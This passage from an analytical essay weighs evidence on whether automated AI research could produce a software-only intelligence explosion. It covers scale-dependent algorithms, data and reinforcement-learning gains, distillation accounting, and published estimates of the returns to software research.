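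The correction would change the example of the four years without discoveries. If the mixture-of-experts design's gain over a dense transformer grows with compute, a comparison with the dense transformer would also show progress, although probably less than a comparison with an LSTM. Only a comparison with the mixture-of-experts design itself would show none. The researchers' figure of zero depends on their 2-fold assumption, but their argument that the rate of progress depends on the comparison does not.

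### The case against a software-only explosion

Compute would stay fixed in a software-only intelligence explosion, so a forecast of one should use how fast software improved at a given amount of compute. The usual estimates are too high for this purpose because they include the extra benefit that older algorithms gained from larger training runs.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. If effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year (3-fold from software and 5-fold from compute), software improving 1.6-fold a year would by itself give only about 17 percent of that pace. AI researchers would have to speed up software research almost sixfold to restore the old pace, and about 58-fold to fit ten years of progress into one. With a 46 percent software share, the required speedups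 were 2.2-fold and 22-fold.

These higher requirements are probably too pessimistic, because the 1.6-fold rate leaves out improvements in data. The level at which compute is frozen also matters. The 155-fold estimate holds compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is far below what a leading laboratory uses and too low for scale-dependent algorithms to help much. A laboratory that stopped adding chips in 2026 could still train very large models, where such algorithms already work well.

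DeepSeek is a partial example. It trained DeepSeek-V3 with 2.8 million hours of chip time, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most important innovations, including its mixture-of-experts design, work best at large scale. A company with limited compute could therefore benefit from them, though DeepSeek still used tens of millions of times more compute than the experiments described above. Whether a laboratory could discover such algorithms without growing compute is a separate question.

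### Davidson's test

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms weaken the case for an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. His *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses invented numbers to argue that the size of the error depends on how companies measure their progress.

Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and better algorithms. Using the scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms, it estimates that matching the new model with those algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The company divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and reports a software gain of about 3-fold. Davidson guesses that rumours of 10-fold gains a year come from calculations like this.

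The calculation compares the 2025 and 2026 algorithms at the larger scale of 2026, but during a software-only explosion the company would have to use the new algorithms with the old amount of compute. Davidson therefore proposes a second test, training a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. In his example, the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this model, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

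The difference between 3-fold and 2.5-fold may significantly affect r, the returns to software research. Estimates of r use the growth rate of software efficiency, which is calculated from the logarithm of the efficiency gain. Before rounding, the company's first result is 3.3-fold, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about 24 percent smaller than the logarithm of 3.3. An estimate of 1.2 for r would therefore fall to about 0.9, from above the threshold for an explosion to below it.

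Davidson mainly argues, however, that companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute then has little time to grow between measurements, and companies compare each new method with a recent one. A company would count the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers once, when it switched, and would not add to it as its training runs grew.

Suppose that in the invented example the improvements arrive evenly through the year and the company measures them every three months. The gap between the usual measure and the downscaled one, in logarithms, shrinks to about a quarter, and an r of 1.2 falls only to about 1.1. Under these assumptions, frequent measurement removes most of the error.

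This answers the objection well, but only for measurements that companies make internally. Davidson is guessing how they make them, and he asks them to publish the data that would show whether he is right. Public estimates use models released over many years, so they could still contain a large error. Companies would also have to run the smaller training experiment, because the usual measurement cannot show how much of the gain depends on scale.

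### Why the effect could go either way

Forethought describes scale dependence as part of a plausible argument either for or against an intelligence explosion. The argument against is that if software efficiency doubled every 13 months with compute held constant, rather than every 7 or 8 as people had thought, future progress on fixed hardware will probably be slower too. Even the 13-month figure depends almost entirely on the switch to transformers, without which the doubling time would be much longer.

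The argument in favour of a software-only explosion is that each scale of compute may have its own useful algorithms, many of which researchers cannot find until training runs are large enough for the benefits to appear. If so, what they found at 10¹⁸ or 10²² FLOP is weak evidence of how much they could find at a much larger scale. Forethought imagines compute growing to 10³² FLOP before an explosion begins. AI researchers might then discover many algorithms that nobody could have used at 10²⁷ FLOP.

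The argument in favour is weaker as a forecast, because there is no evidence that the undiscovered algorithms would be better than the old ones. It mostly makes the future less certain. Two large changes in about a decade are also too few to show how often such changes occur. But the argument does give a reason not to treat the slower rate as an upper limit. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so laboratories have had little time to explore what works at the scale they have just reached. Fast AI researchers might find a lot there before running out of ideas, even without more chips.

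Scale dependence also affects proposals to slow AI down by limiting training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, so they would also restrict algorithmic research. Forethought argues that the cap alone would work better than they expect if most of the past decline depended on growing compute. After ten years of 3-fold annual improvement, a capped run would match one about 59,000 times larger that used the algorithms available when the cap began. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the factor would be about 110.

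Slowing algorithmic progress while letting compute grow would be harder. Another proposal, AI 2040, is to increase training runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to hold back algorithms. Forethought doubts that this would work, because scale-dependent algorithms become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might now beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, which researchers would be unlikely to miss.

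## Gains from better data and from training after pretraining

The experiments on transformers and LSTMs mostly left out software progress from better training data and from training after pretraining. A lab with a fixed number of chips could in principle keep improving both.

### Data against design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and design by training combinations of old and new versions of each. For every year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public text collection and an open model recipe, meaning a published design with its optimizer and training settings. They trained the combinations at several sizes, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections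 draw on scrapes of the whole internet and use much more elaborate filters, including models trained to predict which text will improve performance.

Patel and Han used a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because pretraining loss would have been a poor way to compare these models, which were trained on different text. Benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated their training runs with different random starting points.

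At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were equivalent to 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes to 3.7 times. Adding the two effects explains 88 percent of the variance in scores, so they hardly interact. Multiplying the two compute gains gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and data accounts for about two thirds of it on a log scale. At an even pace, four years of better data would give about a 5-fold gain, close to the 6.5-fold gap that Gundlach's team could not explain.

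Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little, because they think its main contribution was to make larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, and memory and bandwidth run out. Much of the work on new designs has gone into solving these problems. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure that contribution, because GPT-2's recipe already worked at larger sizes.

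The gain from better data may also shrink in larger models. A small model has little capacity, so developers have to choose its training text carefully, while a large model can train on a lot of poor text and still learn from the rest. Heavy filtering also leaves less text to train on. By DeepMind's formula for the loss, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP works best with about 7 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is large enough for a single pass. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 4 trillion tokens, or roughly 450 passes through OpenWebText. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over carefully chosen text give worse results than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. Frontier developers need even more text because, to get small models that are cheap to run, they train them on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size.

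The 12-fold figure therefore probably overstates how much filtering helps a frontier model. It also leaves out the benefit of having a larger dataset, which helps at large scale but made no difference to the small runs.

A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of larger models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute that two families from 2023 needed to reach the same scores. None of the three used synthetic data, and the Gopher paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain the difference, so better training text is a plausible explanation. But the more efficient models are the older ones, so the gap shows how much developers differ and doesn't help to estimate a yearly rate of improvement.

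### Teachers and students

Some of the largest data gains come from distillation and, more broadly, from training on synthetic data, meaning explanations, exercises or solutions written by a model.

Studies of software progress usually count only the training compute of the small "student" model and leave out that of its larger "teacher". Suppose the student uses $S$, the teacher used $T$, and the old method would need $M$ to match the student. If $n$ students share one teacher, the measured gain and the gain with the teacher included are

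$$G_{\text{measured}} = \frac{M}{S}, \qquad G_{\text{full}} = \frac{M}{S + T/n}$$

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters, and its training used about 3 percent as much compute as BERT's. If we ignore the small loss of capability, $M$ equals $T$, and the measured gain is 33-fold. If we include BERT's training, the gain is 0.97, so there is no saving. If BERT's training compute had been split across ten distilled models, the gain would have been about 7.7-fold.

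Even the full formula leaves out the inference compute that the teacher uses to write the training text.

Which gain is relevant depends on whether the laboratory already owns the teacher. If it does, it has already spent $T$, and the 33-fold saving is real. In a software-only explosion, models that take less compute to run would let the laboratory run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, but would not make the researchers any more capable.

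### Learning from graded attempts

Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem and the program grades them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. In its simplest form, the change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

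$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is an attempt, $p_\theta(a_i)$ is the probability that the model produces it, $R_i$ is its grade (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), $\bar{R}$ is the average grade and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI doesn't publish the details. The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that the company began combining reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data around 2023 or 2024.

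The method requires a model that is already fairly good. If every attempt is wrong, every grade equals the average, so each term in the sum is zero and the model learns nothing. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 90 percent it succeeds about once in 190, and at 99 percent about three times in five. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore cuts the average number of attempts needed to get a correct one by a factor of more than 100.

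The gains from reinforcement learning depend partly on the size of the model. Epoch AI thinks that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even though the ideas behind it could have come earlier. The gains may also depend on how much compute is used for reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI cites Khatri and colleagues (2025), who found that better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. If the slope gets steeper, the gain grows with the size of the run, as the transformer's gain over the LSTM did. But one set of curves is weak evidence, and nobody outside the laboratories has published a comparison at frontier scale.

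### How much compute it uses

Developers rarely say how they divide a model's training compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Scher guesses that training after pretraining used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining in most models, but this guess covers only models released up to 2025.

For more recent models, the best information is an upper limit. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic that its figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. Willison (2025) quotes a note in which Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, says Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens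 of millions of dollars to train.

The split matters because a small component can grow fast without raising the total much. If a model's pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and its reinforcement learning uses 0.1, ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.1 to 2, or 1.8-fold. A study that counts all training compute will attribute most of the improvement to software, and one that counts only pretraining will attribute all of it. The next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5-fold. So part of what looks like software progress since 2024 may come from expanding reinforcement learning while it used little compute, and further expansion adds much more to the total once reinforcement learning makes up half of the run.

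### GPT-4o and o3

In 2025 Anson Ho and co-author Berg estimated that the first reasoning models did about as well on tests such as GPQA and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute. Other figures for gains from training after pretraining are rougher. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated that most individual techniques were equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute, and Anthropic's safety policy gives 3-fold a year without an explanation.

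In December 2026 Kaplan published a more direct comparison. He set pretraining loss beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
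|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by no more than 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet made a smaller gain with nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital.

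Epoch AI found that non-reasoning models have improved by about 6 points a year on its own version of the index. At that rate, a gain of 22 points would take more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 can be used to convert these gains roughly into pretraining compute. It had about ten times more pretraining than GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. If GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, then ten times the compute added 10 points, and o3's 22-point gain was equivalent to about 10²·², or 160, times the pretraining compute. The same arithmetic gives about 35 times for o1. Both figures are well above the estimate of ten, and they are probably too high, because GPT-4.5 seems to have been inefficient for its size, and a better model would have gained more than 10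 points from the same compute.

There are other reasons to discount the comparison. Anthropic's index scores come from different evaluation set-ups. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5, so some of o3's gain may have come from GPT-4.5's very large training run. Reasoning models also write many more tokens per answer. If a model uses ten times as many, a laboratory can run only a tenth as many copies on the same chips. Most of the benchmarks that show fast progress have answers that are easy to check, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

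Even so, a gain of this size at constant loss means that pretraining can't explain most of OpenAI's progress in those years. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. This is a little too strong. He mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pretraining could also have improved while the loss stayed flat, if the newer models reached the same loss with less compute.

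### Whether the gains need more hardware

Automated researchers seem able to pursue better data without more chips, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said in an interview with Patel. Many past improvements in training data are the kind they could find by training models on different text and comparing the results. Patel and Han agree that progress in data might speed up a lot once AI systems do the research.

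Small trials take little compute. At its peak speed, one Nvidia H800 chip can do 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, and training Grok 4 took enough compute for 50 million runs of that size. But if the value of careful selection falls as models grow, a small trial can lead researchers to pick the wrong text for a large model. They would then have to confirm their best ideas in larger runs, and with a fixed stock of chips they could do only a few.

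The contrary worry is that useful data will run out. People are not writing enough new text to match what is already on the internet, and developers can filter the existing text only so far. If synthetic text doesn't help much, improvements in data, the main driver of pretraining progress, will stall. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text and have no particular reason to think it will fail.

A shortage of text would hurt a laboratory less if its hardware were fixed. By DeepMind's formula, a training run with ten times the compute needs about 3.5 times as much text, and that growth uses up the text on the internet. A laboratory that keeps its runs the same size needs about the same amount each time. It would be limited instead by how much the quality of a given number of tokens can improve, and there is no good estimate of that limit.

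Graded tasks for reinforcement learning are perhaps the better prospect. Epoch AI suggests that building better tasks could be enough for a software-only explosion, though it doesn't know how far this could go. Writing a task and a program to grade it needs no large training run, and AI systems could do much of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on this work and other data costs. Practising on the tasks does use chips, because the model has to write every attempt, and those chips could otherwise run AI researchers and their experiments. More reliable models would need somewhat fewer chips because they would waste fewer attempts.

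MIT FutureTech's essay *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* takes a less hopeful view. It argues that algorithms and data are "downstream of compute", since many essential ideas existed long before the hardware to carry them out. Reinforcement learning fits this account fairly well, because it became useful only once pretraining had produced models that could sometimes get a long solution right. A laboratory that froze its hardware now would keep the benefit of having crossed that threshold, but it might not reach the next one, if there is one.

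The gains have continued since o3. Epoch AI gave o3 a score of 147 in April 2025, and its *AI software progress* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 13 points a year. Some of that came from pretraining, which began to improve quickly again in 2026. In his essay on the period before that, Anson Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought data improvements explained this better than scale-dependent algorithms did. That period is the closest on record to a test on fixed hardware, but only the size of the training runs stayed roughly level. The laboratories' total compute, which they also use for experiments and for generating synthetic data, was still growing severalfold a year.

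## Whether software research yields enough to feed itself

Software research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up. A laboratory can remove duplicated text from its training data, or correct the balance between model size and data, only once, and the next gain of the same size takes more work. But better software also lets the laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. Progress keeps speeding up if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas; otherwise it jumps once and then slows. Forecasters use an equation from economics to weigh these two effects and estimate r, the returns to software research.

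### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 to explain the growth of a whole economy's productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, review the ways of fitting it to data, including data on software. For software it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

This is the equation that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used for compute slowdowns, with $R$, the amount of research under way, in place of experiment compute, and with a constant, $\theta$. The exponent $\lambda$ now allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, because some of them do the same work. Dividing both sides by $A$, software efficiency, gives the growth rate:

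$$g_A = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

With a constant staff and $\beta = 1$, ideas get harder to find so quickly that the growth rate halves each time software efficiency doubles. Growth also slows at any other $\beta$ above zero, so a human laboratory has to keep hiring to keep software efficiency growing at a steady rate.

If AI research were fully automated, a developer could add researchers without hiring. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one developer could run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI agents wrote about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that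 expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI uses all of this compute for research, which would leave none for serving customers.

If inference efficiency doubles, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g_A = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $c$ is another constant. When $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, each improvement in software raises the growth rate. When it is smaller, each improvement lowers it. Since $r = \lambda/\beta$, the dividing line is $r = 1$.

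Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before. Suppose an automated laboratory takes six months to complete its first doubling and its researchers never duplicate each other's work ($\lambda = 1$).

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 6 months | 16 months | 54 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
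| 2.7 | 6 months | 1 month | 4 days |

If r stayed at 2.7, doubling times would shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 17 months. Nobody expects that to happen, and Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will reach physical limits.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives another reason to doubt that growth would become infinite. He shows that this can happen in finite time only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a new model takes about three months, so a doubling every four days would require a way to improve models without retraining them from scratch. Ord also shows that under some plausible growth equations, though not the usual one, growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity, so it can be explosive in any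 practical sense without a mathematical singularity.

He describes the result as an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers increase in number but don't get smarter. He regards it as a lower bound, since a lab could also use its researchers to make smarter models. Chan and colleagues account for this by assuming that a gain in training efficiency, which lets a lab train a more capable model on the same chips, has the same effect as adding a proportional number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

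### Estimating r from past growth

No laboratory has yet run AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips for long enough to measure r directly, so researchers estimate it from the years when people did the work. If research inputs and software efficiency both grew at steady rates, then $g_A$ was constant. Taking logarithms of the equation for $g_A$ and differentiating gives $0 = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research inputs, and so

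$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

In steady growth, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so r equals the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Erdil and colleagues recommend the ratio only for rough estimates, because it can mislead when $\lambda$ is small.

Tadepalli bases the denominator on staff numbers at the leading laboratories since late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 natural-log units a year, and headcount across the laboratories grew about 140 percent a year. He settles on 0.86, or roughly 2.4-fold growth a year. Dividing the published efficiency rates by 0.86 gives very different answers depending on which rate is used.

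| Growth in software efficiency | Natural logarithm per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold in eleven years (changes whose gain does not depend on scale) | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1.6-fold a year (data and model size held constant) | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Doubling every 13 months (compute held constant) | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Doubling every 8 months (pretraining) | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 3.2-fold a year (inference) | 1.17 | 1.4 |
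| 6-fold a year (benchmark scale) | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold a year (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.30 | 2.7 |

The break-even rate is a doubling about every ten months, so software research can feed itself if the 8-month figure is right but not if the 13-month figure is.

The estimate of r also depends on the figure used for staff growth. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used growth of only 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff, which would raise r from 1.2 to 2.2 at the 8-month rate. Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by about 23 percent a year, which would give an r of 5. That probably overstates r, because frontier laboratories were growing much faster than the sector.

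Growth in training compute does not appear in the fraction, so compute's share of past progress is weak evidence about r. If software efficiency grew 3-fold a year and training compute grew 5-fold, software would account for 41 percent of progress and r would be 1.3. If compute had grown 50-fold instead, software's share would fall to 22 percent, but r would still be 1.3. Conversely, if efficiency doubled every year while compute grew only 1.2-fold, software would account for 79 percent of progress, but r would be 0.8 and progress at an automated laboratory would slow down.

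Compute does affect r indirectly, because the measured efficiency gains include the extra benefit of larger training runs.

### Published estimates

Computer chess has some of the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have updated it frequently since 2013 and measured how much each update improved its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into efficiency, counting about 100 Elo rating points as one doubling of speed. Progress was mostly smooth but jumped in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so the researchers used a statistical model that allows for jumps. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That error implies a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, so the estimate is some evidence against an explosion but doesn't rule one out.

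Others have read the same study more optimistically. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, uses about 1.25 as the typical value from the study's chess, computer vision and other software data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the returns may be high enough for accelerating growth but that the evidence is not conclusive, and recommends preparing for the possibility.

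Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the pace of software improvement in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers working on them. They put r between 1 and 4 and conclude that an explosion is likely in their model. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research input by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Their central estimates of r are 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. For reinforcement learning, the 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is too wide to be much use. They think the data are weak and the usual model is misspecified, and they recommend experiments instead of more curve fitting.

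| Study | Central estimate of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | None | 1 to 4 | Several software fields |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Pooled efficiency estimates |

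Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every reported interval except Ho and Whitfill's for language models includes values below 1. Counting papers' authors is also a poor way to measure research effort. Depending on how narrowly the researcher defines the field, the count can miss people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped or include people who contributed nothing.

Erdil and colleagues applied the same equation to the American economy, where productivity and the number of researchers had risen together closely, with a correlation of 0.974. As a result, 67 years of data gave about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect. AI data have the same weakness, because researchers, compute and software efficiency have all grown steadily at the same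 time.

Anson Ho, one of the researchers behind the chess estimate, has since become less confident either way. In an essay for Epoch AI, he notes that many estimates of r assume software progress of 3-fold a year, and that his newer guess of 10-fold should raise them several-fold. The formula implies a smaller correction, since ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. He also thinks the estimates count gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers. On balance, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before writing the essay, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance to a very large one, in which software improves by five orders of magnitude in a year.

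### How fast it would accelerate

Forecasting the speed of an explosion requires the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, not only their ratio r. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields and got $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the growth rate rises tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

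That calculation depends on an unusually high value of $\lambda$. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress 2.6-fold, as if they made each other more productive. Jones's model normally keeps $\lambda$ at or below 1. If r is still 1.4 but $\lambda$ is 0.3, each doubling takes 94 percent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about six years instead of 17 months. Software would also have to improve by about twelve orders of magnitude in those six years, which may be more than is possible. The historical data give a rough value for r but hardly constrain $\lambda$, so the timing of an explosion remains very uncertain.

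The exponent of 0.3 comes from Davidson and his co-author Tom Houlden (2025), who use it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They start from an estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers, then adjust it in stages.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
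| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Training after pretraining adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing, so no new scale-dependent algorithms become available | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse between now and full automation, assumed to come around 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections happen to cancel. An error in any one of them could move r across the threshold. The doubling for capability, for example, is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden also calculated r counting only lower running costs, not capability, and got 1 to 2.

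The correction for fixed hardware multiplies r by 9/16, the ratio of Erdil and Besiroglu's 9-month doubling time for image classifiers to Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. This correction is better supported than it looks, because the 7 and 13 months from Gundlach's language-model experiments have almost the same ratio.

### What the 60 percent forecast depends on

Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either way. They spread probability evenly across that range on a log scale, which puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1. This is the basis for their statement that progress will probably accelerate. The 58 percent reflects their uncertainty about r and adds no evidence about its value.

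To turn r into a forecast, they simulate a laboratory that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Drawing partly on a survey of five AI researchers, they guess that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They then assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which they place six to sixteen orders of magnitude away. From these inputs, they forecast a 60 percent chance of more than three years of progress in one year and a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

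These percentages depend much more on the initial jump than on r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of past progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and fitting in ten years requires 20 times. If the pace never changed after the initial jump, their range for the jump would give a 60 percent chance of at least the first speed-up and a 17 percent chance of at least the second. Their simulations give 57 and 18 percent before rounding, so the acceleration in some simulations and the slowdown in others nearly cancel on average.

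Software's share of past progress matters for this kind of forecast. If the share were 30 percent instead of half, fitting three years of progress into one would take a tenfold speed-up, and the same calculation would give 42 percent instead of 60.

Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and warn that their guess about the limits of software is especially weak. One objection they raise is that AI systems less capable than the ones they simulate would already have found many of the easier improvements, leaving less for the explosion. When they added a gradual build-up of AI assistance, with more room for improvement and a higher starting r, the chance of ten years of AI progress in one year rose to 32 percent.

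### Tadepalli's two conditions

All of these estimates treat AI researchers as interchangeable. If a better model counts as twice as many researchers, then enough copies of a worse model can match it. Tadepalli finds this implausible because the usual equation, taken literally, means that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

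His alternative divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of inference compute produces on those tasks. People do the remaining tasks, and a shortage on one task is hard to make up with extra work on another. Two ceilings on research output, $R$, follow:

$$R \le L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

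$L$ is the number of human researchers, $X$ is the work of the AI systems, measured in human researchers, and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is how easily work on one task can replace work on another. Nobody has measured it for AI research, so Tadepalli uses the value from GATE, 0.61.

Making AI more efficient can't replace making it more capable, because the share of tasks AI can do limits research output. If AI can do half of the tasks, output can never be more than about six times what the human staff could produce alone, however many AI systems the laboratory runs. If it can do 90 percent, the limit is about 370 times. People still have to do the remaining tasks, which become the bottleneck, and more efficient AI doesn't speed them up.

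Capability gains can't replace efficiency gains because the supply of AI labour limits how much automation can add to output. If the chips can run AI systems worth exactly as much as the human staff, total output can only double, even if those systems learn to do every task. Automating more tasks spreads the same AI labour more thinly, while efficiency gains increase its supply, much as population growth increases the supply of workers.

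An explosion therefore needs two kinds of returns to be above 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The efficiency returns, $r_E$, are the familiar ratio, with $g_\nu$ as the growth rate of efficiency. The capability returns, $r_C$, measure how quickly the ceiling set by human-only tasks rises. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the smaller of the two.

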